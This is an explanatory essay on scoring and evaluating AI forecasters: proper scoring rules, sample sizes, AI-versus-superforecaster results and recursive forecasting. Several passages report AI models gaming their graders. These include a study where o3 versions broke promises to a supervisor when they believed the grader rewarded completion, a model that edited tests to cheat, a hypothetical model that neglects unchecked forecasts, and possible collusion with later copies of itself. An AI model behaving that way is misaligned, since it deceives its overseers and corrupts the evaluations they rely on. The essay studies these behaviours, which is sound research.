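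Some additions to a proper scoring rule, such as a bonus of the same size for every forecast, don't weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. Ye and colleagues deduct points for badly formatted answers, which is safe because a model can follow the format and still state an honest probability. A rating for clear writing would be safe for the same reason, as long as the judge gives equally clear arguments the same credit whether they support a forecast of 60% or 95%.

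Honesty is less obviously optimal when the model is also rewarded for correct answers, as Chandak and colleagues did for questions without answer choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLCR, a method developed by Damani and colleagues at MIT, which gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. The point for correctness doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so honesty remains optimal. If an answer has probability c of being right, the expected reward for giving it with honest confidence is c − c(1 − c) = c². This rises with c, so the model also does best by giving the most likely answer.

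Replacing the Brier score with the log score breaks the second part. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence gets 0. By this calculation, the absurd answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best real answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) accordingly notes that the proof of RLCR's guarantee covers only a particular class of proper rules.

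### What the score never touches

Even an undistorted score measures only the forecast probability, not the reasoning behind it. Two models that both forecast 70% on the same question get the same reward, even if one weighed the evidence and the other invented it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* points out that a model can hardly reach the right answer in mathematics without sound intermediate steps. A forecasting model, however, can bet on 0% or 100% and be right by luck, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the bet.

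The score constrains the text only loosely, as the output lengths in Turtel and colleagues' experiment show. The model trained on Beta(8,8) produced seven times as much text as the one trained on the spherical score, and its forecasts were less accurate. Training gave neither model any incentive to write for a reader. Someone who wants to check why a model's forecast is 70% therefore cannot assume that the explanation is as trustworthy as the number.

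Proper scoring rules also don't stop a model from choosing easy questions. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.02 on events with a 2% chance and 0.25 on even bets. An AI analyst that could decide which companies to cover would improve its average by choosing the predictable ones, even if every forecast was honest. GRPO avoids this problem when the developer assigns the questions, because it compares a forecast only with other forecasts of the same question. Developers also need to penalize refusals, because every Brier reward is zero or negative, and a model that got zero for not answering would do best by never forecasting. Under the Brier score, Turtel and colleagues gave unreadable answers a reward of −1, the same as the worst possible forecast.

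Finally, people often want advice, and a good probability doesn't guarantee good advice. Suppose a share has a 60% chance of rising 5% and a 40% chance of falling 10%. A model that gives a 60% chance of a rise has the probability exactly right. If it also recommends buying, following that advice has an expected loss of 1%, but the model's Brier score doesn't change. To evaluate the advice, the developer would have to score the return as well, which brings back the noise of single price changes.

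### Rewarding only the winner

A proper score also loses its guarantee when forecasters care about their rank and not their points. Many forecasting contests rank people by a proper score and give a prize only to those at the top. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, illustrate the problem with an example of two forecasters and one event. The first believes the chance is 80%, and the second reports 90%. If the first forecaster honestly reports 80%, she gets the better score only if the event does not happen, so she expects a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so she expects an 80% chance.

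This happens in real contests. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on the data science platform Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. He said in an interview that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is one half plus half the difference between their Brier scores. In the example above, the first forecaster would expect a 50.5% chance of winning by saying 80% and a 49.4% chance by saying 95%. The less accurate forecaster will often win a single lottery, so the organizer can hold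 one for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster then becomes increasingly likely to win as the number of events grows, provided that the outcomes are independent.

The same problem would arise in a training run that rewarded only the best of several attempts. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 and a model forecasts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.9 scores best if the event happens and the 0.5 scores best if it doesn't, so the honest forecast of 0.7 is never rewarded. GRPO without the division avoids this by giving every attempt credit in proportion to its score.

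Developers can still create a contest by accident, for instance by training many versions of a model and keeping the one at the top of a leaderboard. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) notes that prizes for the top ranks distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions. A version that exaggerates its confidence has a good chance of coming first on a short test through a few lucky guesses, but on a long test its errors outweigh them.

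## How many outcomes it takes to tell skill from luck

The simplest way to deal with a late outcome is to wait for it. A developer records each forecast with its date, leaves it unchanged until the question resolves, and then scores it against the outcome, without relying on a judge's opinion. The score usually arrives too late to adjust the weights that produced the forecast, but it can still help the developer choose, for example, which of two training methods to use for the next model. Because a single score mostly reflects luck, the developer has to wait for many outcomes, and telling two good forecasters apart can take thousands.

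### The sample-size formula

Suppose two models forecast the same questions, and the developer subtracts the second model's Brier score from the first's on each question. The average of these differences estimates the gap in skill, and their standard deviation, σ, measures the noise. For example, if the first model forecasts 60% and the second 40% for an event with a 50% chance, the difference is −0.20 if the event happens and +0.20 if it does not. Here σ is 0.2, although neither model is better. Over n independent questions, the noise in the average is σ/√n.

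By convention, a good test mistakes luck for skill no more than 5% of the time and finds a real gap 80% of the time. If the real gap is δ, this takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 7.85 × σ²/δ²

independent questions. The 1.96 is how many standard errors from zero the measured gap must be to count as significant, and the 0.84 raises the chance of getting there from 50% to 80%.

One example of a realistic gap is 0.017 Brier points. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) led the best AI systems by that much on the benchmark ForecastBench early in 2026.

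| Real gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 130 |
| 0.017 | about 1,100 |
| 0.01 | about 3,100 |
| 0.005 | about 12,600 |

With only 300 questions, the test would miss a gap of 0.017 more than two thirds of the time. The figures depend heavily on σ, which is smaller when the two models usually give similar forecasts. Halving σ cuts the required number of questions to a quarter.

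Noise therefore adds to the delay. Suppose a developer can find 400 independent questions a year, each of which takes nine months to resolve. Asking 1,100 of them takes two years and nine months, and the last one resolves nine months after that. Bastani and colleagues equate a gap of 0.017 with about one year of progress in language models, so newer models would probably have overtaken both forecasters before the developer knew which was better.

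### Sixteen races in one election

The formula counts independent questions, but many forecasts succeed or fail together. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compares its forecasts for 16 US Senate races with Polymarket's, both taken from the day before the November election. Its forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska.

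A σ of 0.2 would give a standard error of 0.05, more than three times the gap, even if the races were independent, which they were not. The superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket that the Democrats would win in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four did. Those races accounted for about 0.19 points of the superforecasters' total lead of 0.24. If a late national swing had given all four to the Republicans and changed nothing else, Polymarket would have led by about 0.024 points per race.

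A standard correction divides the number of questions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions in each related group and ρ is the correlation between the score differences within a group. If ρ is 0.3, the 16 races are worth only 16/5.5 = 2.9 independent questions. Adding more races from the same election could never raise this above 1/0.3 = 3.3. A developer whose questions come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.25 needs twice as many as the formula gives, or about 2,200 to detect a gap of 0.017.

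Forecasts about AI itself may be correlated in the same way. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty, so this case alone proves little. A run of similar misses looks like stronger evidence of poor forecasting, but many of them share a single cause, the speed of AI research, so they amount to far fewer independent misses.

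Asking about the same event on several dates, as Ye and colleagues did, has the same drawback, because it adds scores but hardly any independent outcomes.

### Sixteen years for an investment strategy

The same arithmetic applies to investment returns, with years in place of questions. A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of that excess return. A strategy that earns 5% more than the safe rate with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. After T years, its t-statistic, the average excess return divided by its standard error, is typically about

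t = Sharpe ratio × √T.

Analysts often treat a t-statistic of 2 as the point where luck becomes an unlikely explanation. An investment strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 takes (2/0.5)² = 16 years to reach that point.

| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Years to an expected t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

After 16 years, the strategy has only an even chance of reaching 2, because its actual record may fall below its average. It needs about 32 years to have an 80% chance.

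Using daily returns doesn't shorten the test. An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is a daily ratio of about 0.5/√252 = 0.031, so the test needs about 4,000 trading days, which is still 16 years. Making more independent bets at the same time does help, because it raises the Sharpe ratio. A fund that makes thousands of small, unrelated trades can show skill within a year or two, but an analyst who recommends a few shares to hold for five years can't, because even 16 years contain only three complete holding periods that don't overlap.

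Picking the best of many strategies can also make luck look like skill. On average, the best of 100 strategies with no skill and unrelated returns will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 in its first year. A developer who kept that one and ignored the other 99 would have a t-statistic well above 2 but no reason to expect further profits.

### What AI trading records show

In *The New Quant*, Fu (2025) surveys more than fifty studies and finds evidence that language models' readings of news, company filings and earnings calls predict returns in certain settings. But the studies control leakage and report trading costs inconsistently. A strategy that trades often for small gains may lose all of them to costs. Fu recommends giving the model each document only once traders could have read it, deducting commissions and spreads, and comparing the results with those of simple strategies.

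A longer record reduces the influence of luck, but avoiding leakage requires a shorter one, because a 16-year backtest (a trial on past data) covers years that a current language model has already read about. Suppose that remembered outcomes add 5% a year to a worthless strategy with a volatility of 10%. It then appears to have a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and after 16 simulated years its t-statistic is about 2. Extending the backtest would make this false result look more certain. If the developer uses just the nine months since the model's training cutoff, a strategy with real skill needs a Sharpe ratio of about 2.3 to reach the same t-statistic.

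Live trading avoids this leakage, but the best-known results are anecdotes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays startup founders' claims of turning $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi and of beating the stock market by 25%, but cautions that the second could be luck. If an AI fund's return typically differs from the market's by 25 percentage points in a year, about one unskilled fund in six will be that far ahead after its first year, and its founders will have more reason to mention their results than the founders of the other five.

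The Kalshi claim is harder to explain by luck. Someone who bets at fair odds without any skill has at most a 1/k chance of ever multiplying their money by k, because their expected balance never rises. For the claimed gain, that chance is at most about 1 in 57,000. But many people trade, and journalists hear from the winners. Even if the trader is skilled, the skill may be in reacting to news faster than others, which wouldn't help predict an election nine months away.

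Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a more controlled test by the Financial Times, which backtested an AI system on US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards and took precautions against leakage. The system matched the market's forecasts, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. The Federal Reserve sets rates at eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered fewer than twenty decisions, too few to rule out a small advantage for either the system or the market.

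Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. A week before the September 2025 meeting, they were 100% sure of a rate cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. They were right, but anyone who rounded the market's forecast up to 100% would have been right too. If ten such decisions each had a 92% chance of going the expected way, someone who always said 100% would have a 43% chance of getting all ten right.

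### AI and the best human forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, which the institute runs, generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes the rest from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform and market questions, which more often call for judgment about one-off events.

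The institute tested each system against the assumption that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if there were no real difference, luck would produce one at least this large 14% of the time. None of these results establishes a difference in accuracy. They don't establish equality either, because a test with too few questions can give high p-values even when the difference is real.

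The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the latest models answered none of the same questions. It therefore compares Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, using a statistical extrapolation that it says becomes less reliable with time. This loses the main advantage of the paired comparison above, where the effect of an unusually hard question largely cancels out because both forecasters answer it.

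Good Judgment objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. It cites experimental evidence that teams outperform individuals. It also objects that some of the questions taken from markets, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered largely from databases. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objection about the baseline is sound, and the institute concedes part of it.

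In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, forecasters also complain that AI developers get several attempts. The effect of this can be as large as the original gap. If a developer enters ten equally accurate versions of a system, and luck affects each average score independently with a standard error of 0.012 (the figure for 300 questions when σ is 0.2), the best of the ten will appear about 0.018 points better than it is.

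The institute also found 17 submissions ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only the automatically generated questions. A system can appear there once 225 of those questions have resolved. If σ is 0.2, 225 questions would be enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 0.037 or more, though the institute's checks suggest that the early rankings are fairly stable.

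The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects that another one-off round would only start the wait for outcomes again, and would prefer a continuous competition in which people can update their forecasts.

Metaculus already uses a fresh human baseline. Each season, it compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the professionals gave it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the history:

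| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20.03 if they gave the actual outcome 57% when the professionals gave it 70%, and −0.26 if they gave it 69.8%. The summer difference of −0.26 has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals to a lead of about 6 for the bots. Narrowing this range to one point either way would take roughly 40 times as many questions.

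Professionals did a little better in the individual rankings, taking the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies only to the best bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, in August. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the companies that build such agents.

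AI's large deficit of 2025 has clearly shrunk, and the best AI systems are now close to the best people on short-term questions. We don't know which side is slightly ahead. Metaculus's questions resolve within months, so even a decisive result there would not show which side is better at forecasting six years ahead.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Comparing forecasters takes so many questions that a developer may prefer to test one model on its own. Good calibration isn't enough to show that the model has skill, because Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can be well calibrated.

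The trick is to choose forecasts at random in a way that corrects past errors. Someone who forecasts the chance of rain each day in multiples of 10% can keep a running surplus for each multiple. The surplus is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number it implied. It can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, so there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has a surplus of zero or more and the higher one has a surplus of zero or less. The forecaster picks randomly between those two.

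Suppose the surplus is 3 at 40% and −1 at 50%, and the forecaster says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. On average, the sum of the squared surpluses rises by 0.43 if it rains and 0.38 if it stays dry. The two increases are close because an error that moves one surplus away from zero tends to move the other toward zero. After many days, the surpluses are small compared with the number of forecasts, and using steps finer than 10% makes the calibration error as small as the forecaster likes.

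The forecaster must choose at random. If the forecasts followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The proof assumes the opponent may know the forecaster's method and past forecasts, but not today's random draw.

Sandroni extended the result in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) to any test on a finite amount of data that someone who knows the true probabilities would almost certainly pass. The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and pass. The minimax theorem of game theory shows that moving first is no disadvantage when players may choose at random. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that passes almost as reliably whatever nature does, though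 finding it may be very hard.

Olszewski and Sandroni's *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) covers tests without a fixed end. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass such a test if each rejection depends only on the outcomes and forecasts up to that moment. Some tests do reject every such forecaster, but they need forecasts that depend on data nobody has seen yet, such as "if the central bank raises rates in March, the chance of a recession will be 30%", and a list of ordinary forecasts doesn't contain these.

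All these results assume the forecaster knows the test. Foster and Vohra's method also needs each outcome in time to correct the next forecast, which makes it useful for daily weather but very slow for questions that take six years to resolve.

Scoring forecasters against each other avoids much of the problem. Suppose rainy and dry days alternate. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who has noticed the pattern scores 0. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved that a simple comparison can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, as long as their forecasts differ enough.

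For each forecaster, the comparison multiplies together the probabilities they gave to what happened. If the first forecaster knows the true probabilities, the ratio of the second forecaster's product to the first's behaves like the balance of a gambler betting at fair odds. The ratio starts at 1 and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how the second forecaster randomises. Its logarithm is the difference between their total log scores, so the log score, which is a proper scoring rule, is enough to make the comparison.

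The guarantee holds only if at least one of the two is well informed. If both are bluffing, one will still come first, and you can't tell from the score difference that neither knew anything.

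## Long-horizon questions and chains of shorter forecasts

Retrospective training and track records supply far more outcomes for questions that resolve within weeks than for questions that take years. A developer who relies on them is therefore assuming that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. It may not, either because distant events call for different skills or because the model has learned that nobody checks its distant forecasts. Recursive forecasting, which Arun proposed in April 2026, is meant to address the second problem by replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short-term ones, so that every forecast gets a reward soon.

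### Unable or unmotivated

In Arun's story about a fictional model called Requiem, real outcomes determined the model's reward only for forecasts of up to about a month, and a separate reward model judged the rest. Requiem's polished answers about the November election turn out wrong even on intermediate questions it should have been able to answer. Arun concludes that Requiem had the ability but no reason to use it.

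This diagnosis makes strong assumptions about the model's motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for motives that centre on performing well in training and evaluations. Arun designed the proposal for the case in which Requiem has such motives and cares only about the near future, but the story leaves open whether it does. The diagnosis also requires the model to recognise which questions the developers will check against events, and to write for the judge on the rest.

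A model could behave the same way without any concept of a grader. If training rewards accuracy on questions with near dates and polish on questions with far ones, it may simply instil those two habits. A model with these habits would need retraining, whereas one that aims for a high grade might improve as soon as it learns that the grading has changed.

The opposing view is that forecasting skill is general. Finding similar past cases, weighing evidence and resisting overconfidence should help with forecasting an interest rate decision, whether it is ten days or ten months away. Chandak and colleagues point to decades of research showing that people can learn to forecast better, and Ye and colleagues' training helped most with the longer forecasts in their test. Both views could be partly right, since training might make a model better at forecasting in general and also teach it when accuracy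 isn't rewarded.

### Evidence that models aim at the grade

A reward-seeker is a model that works out how it will be graded and tries to score well. It is hard to detect because it behaves exactly like an honest model whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about their grader.

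Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences were swapped. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no AI behaviour to imitate.

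The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
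|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding tests in which the grader preferred a harmless style, such as single quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Training made much less difference when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader.

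Flawed rewards may strengthen a model's tendency to adapt to its grader's preferences. One version of gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Swapping the grader's stylistic preference shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. This is a reason to worry about scoring long-horizon forecasts with a reward model that can overrate polished arguments.

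The experiment supports one part of the Requiem story, that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes the grader wants. It used a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, none of which involved forecasting. It is still an open question whether a model can tell which of its forecasts will be checked and forecasts less accurately when they won't be.

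### Accuracy at longer range

Every forecaster tends to do worse at longer horizons, because less of the relevant evidence exists yet. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the Brier scores of language models and of market prices both generally improved as the resolution approached. Some models beat the market at longer horizons, but market prices reflected breaking news faster and were more accurate near resolution. A drop in accuracy at longer horizons is therefore not a sign of missing skill or effort. Comparing different forecasters on the same questions at each horizon is more informative.

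*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compares models trained on the task with GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model, at short and long horizons. The larger trained model scored higher than GLM-5.3 at short horizons (56.4 to 48.9) and lower at long ones (52.3 to 57.4), where a higher score is better. We would expect this result if the training had mainly taught short-range skill, but GLM-5.3 is a different model and may have been better at long horizons for other reasons.

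Simulated worlds let researchers study long horizons without waiting. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models about the future of simulated societies, including their cities, technology and treasuries, and finds that questions about the further future are harder. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares 28 models' forecasting performance on this benchmark with their rank on a general index of AI capability. More capable models tended to forecast better at the nearest horizon (rank correlation 0.67) but worse at the furthest (−0.42).

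The reversal is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from −0.72 to −0.02. It may also depend on the questions, since four of the six quantities, such as population and territory, often declined in the simulated worlds. A model that is good at continuing trends could do well one step ahead and badly once a society starts to collapse. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose a long-range forecaster by its general ability or its short-range scores.

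*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a simpler kind of model, which predicts a physical system step by step and uses each prediction as the input for the next. Models fitted to long horizons also predict well at short ones, while models fitted to short horizons predict worse at long ones. The paper also proves that fitting becomes harder as the horizon grows. A language model doesn't forecast elections this way, so the theorem is only suggestive here.

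The contests in which AI has caught up with top human forecasters don't yet show how well it forecasts over long horizons. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, points out that the resolved questions on ForecastBench skew towards short horizons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so its first ranking can reflect only events in those 50 days.

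### Good forecasters and the speed of AI

Human forecasters have longer records, which show how a habit that works on short-term questions can fail on long-term ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, suggests that forecasters learn from short-term questions to expect little change. It gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who says 0% every year has a better record than someone who correctly says 2%.

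The Brier score hardly corrects this on yearly questions. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the total penalty over the fifty years is 1.00 for the person who always said 0% and 0.98 for the person who always said 2%. The gap is much larger if both instead forecast whether it will happen at some point in the next fifty years. The true chance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, so a forecast of 0% has an expected penalty of 0.64, against 0.23 for a forecast of 64%.

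There is little evidence about how accurately people forecast many years ahead. The essay quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. It also cites later work in which experts forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead with a Brier score of 0.07. That score looks excellent, but "no change" is usually a good forecast for a slow-moving variable.

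AI progress has been a harder test. In 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its 172 questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to what AI actually achieved:

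| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters, who had been chosen for their records on other subjects, did worse here than the experts. Besides expecting too little change, they underestimated the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and a formula that predicted no change beat the typical individual in either group.

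The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 are right, so this result doesn't show whether short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy. When the next group of questions resolves in 2030, researchers will be able to directly compare the accuracy of the same people's forecasts over about three years and about eight.

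More recent forecasts have also been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, a level the companies passed by July. Todd also forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

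Todd attributes these errors partly to assuming that the faster progress since 2024 would slow down again. But most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Alexander reports that some experts doubt AI progress poses any special forecasting problem. Although many of the misses share one cause, they show that forecasters with excellent records on ordinary questions can still be wrong when the underlying trend changes.

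### A chain from August to November

There is fairly good evidence that short-range accuracy is an unreliable guide to long-range accuracy, but only indirect evidence that models neglect distant forecasts on purpose. In either case, a developer would want to give distant forecasts a separate reward that depends on events, which recursive forecasting tries to do.

The idea of chaining forecasts is older than Arun's proposal. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* mentions asking what another group will predict in a year's time, and notes that this adds indirection and work. Arun applies the idea to a single model and uses each later forecast to reward the one before it. For an election on 7 November, the chain looks like this:

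| Date | What the model forecasts | What the developer compares it with | When the reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its own September forecast | The September forecast | 7 September |
| 7 September | Its own October forecast | The October forecast | 7 October |
| 7 October | The winner | The election result | 7 November |

The model receives the reward for each forecast within a month. Its August answer is nominally a prediction about another prediction, but with the right scoring rule it should equal the model's honest estimate of the candidate's chance of winning.

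To see why, let Y be 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise, and let a, s and o be the probabilities stated in August, September and October. The penalties are (a − s)², (s − o)² and (o − Y)². Whenever a forecaster reports p and the penalty is the squared distance from an uncertain number X, the expected penalty is

(p − E[X])² + Var(X),

where E[X] is the average value the forecaster expects and Var(X) is the variance, which the report cannot change. The best report is therefore E[X]. Working backwards from the election gives

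o = E[Y given October's evidence]

s = E[o given September's evidence] = E[Y given September's evidence]

a = E[s given August's evidence] = E[Y given August's evidence].

The last step on each line uses the law of iterated expectations: today's best estimate of tomorrow's best estimate equals today's best estimate. A model that expects to raise its forecast next month already has a reason to raise it now.

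In this invented example, the evidence in August supports a forecast of 60%. A September poll is equally likely to move the forecast to 75% or 45%, and October's news is then equally likely to raise or lower it by 10 points. If the model always forecasts the probability that the evidence supports, its expected penalties are 0.0225 in August, 0.01 in September and 0.2075 in October. These add up to 0.24, which is also the expected Brier score of the August forecast if it is scored only against the election result.

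The chain therefore divides the luck among the three dates without adding any, and most of it falls on the October forecast. The August forecast is compared with a number 15 points away instead of a 0 or a 1, which cuts the variance of its target from 0.24 to 0.0225. By the sample-size formula for track records, a developer would need about a tenth as many questions to detect a given error in the August forecasts. This advantage holds even if the model does not adjust its forecasts to get a better grade.

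However, the August reward is only as good as the September forecast. At first, real outcomes correct only the forecasts made a month before resolution. Once those are accurate, they become good targets for forecasts made two months before, and so on. For this to work, a training run would need questions at every stage. In a run from January to March 2027, a monthly chain for an October 2027 election would produce its first rewards in February, but all of the rewards would depend on forecasts that nobody could yet check.

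### Temporal difference learning

The scheme closely resembles temporal difference learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods that train a system on its own later estimates. The system keeps a value V(s) for each situation s, which estimates the total reward still to come. When it moves to the next situation, s′, it updates the earlier estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is any reward received between s and s′, γ is the discount for later rewards, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. In Arun's election example, s is 7 August and s′ is 7 September. No reward arrives between those dates, so r is 0, and there is no discounting, so γ is 1. The term in square brackets is therefore the September forecast minus the August forecast.

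If the forecast rises from 0.60 in August to 0.75 in September and α is 0.1, the August estimate moves to 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.615. At the final step, the election result replaces V(s′), so an October forecast of 0.65 moves to 0.685 if the candidate wins. A language model has no table of values to edit, so a developer would change its weights to make forecasts nearer the target more likely.

Temporal difference learning makes a system better at estimating, whereas Arun sees recursive forecasting mainly as a way to get honest work out of a model that can already forecast well, by explaining the scoring to it and then scoring it as described. Recursive forecasting might therefore help before any training. If the model is not yet a good forecaster, the training becomes the important part, and the two methods are nearly the same.

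The update moves the earlier estimate towards the later one and never the reverse, and recursive forecasting needs the same one-way rule. Suppose the September forecast was 0.75 and October's evidence supports 0.65. An October forecaster that minimises only its own penalty will forecast 0.65. One that also tries to reduce the September forecast's penalty would minimise (o − 0.75)² + (o − 0.65)² and forecast 0.70, so forecasts would react too slowly to news. The model's short-sightedness, which caused the trouble with Requiem, prevents this by removing the incentive to stay close to the earlier forecast. Arun mentions the danger that a model might collude with its later selves, but is unsure how serious it would be.

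### How a small bias grows

Suppose the model has a slight preference for optimistic answers as well as for reward, and gains 0.04 × p from stating a probability p. By the same calculation as for a judge who likes bold predictions, its best report is 0.02 above the number it expects to be compared with. If the evidence supports 60% throughout and each forecaster knows that the next one has the same preference, the bias builds up from the end of the chain:

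| Forecast | Expected target | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| October | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| September | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| August | 0.64 | 0.66 |

A bias of 0.02 at each of three steps adds up to 0.06 by August, whereas a single direct forecast would have been off by 0.02. With the same bias, the forecast on a six-year question with monthly steps would reach 100% after 20 of the 72 steps. Yearly steps would limit the total error to 0.12, but each reward would take a year to arrive.

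The growth is linear under the Brier score, but Arun notes that it is exponential under the log score. Under the log score, the same kind of preference multiplies the odds by a roughly constant factor at every step, which matters most for unlikely events.

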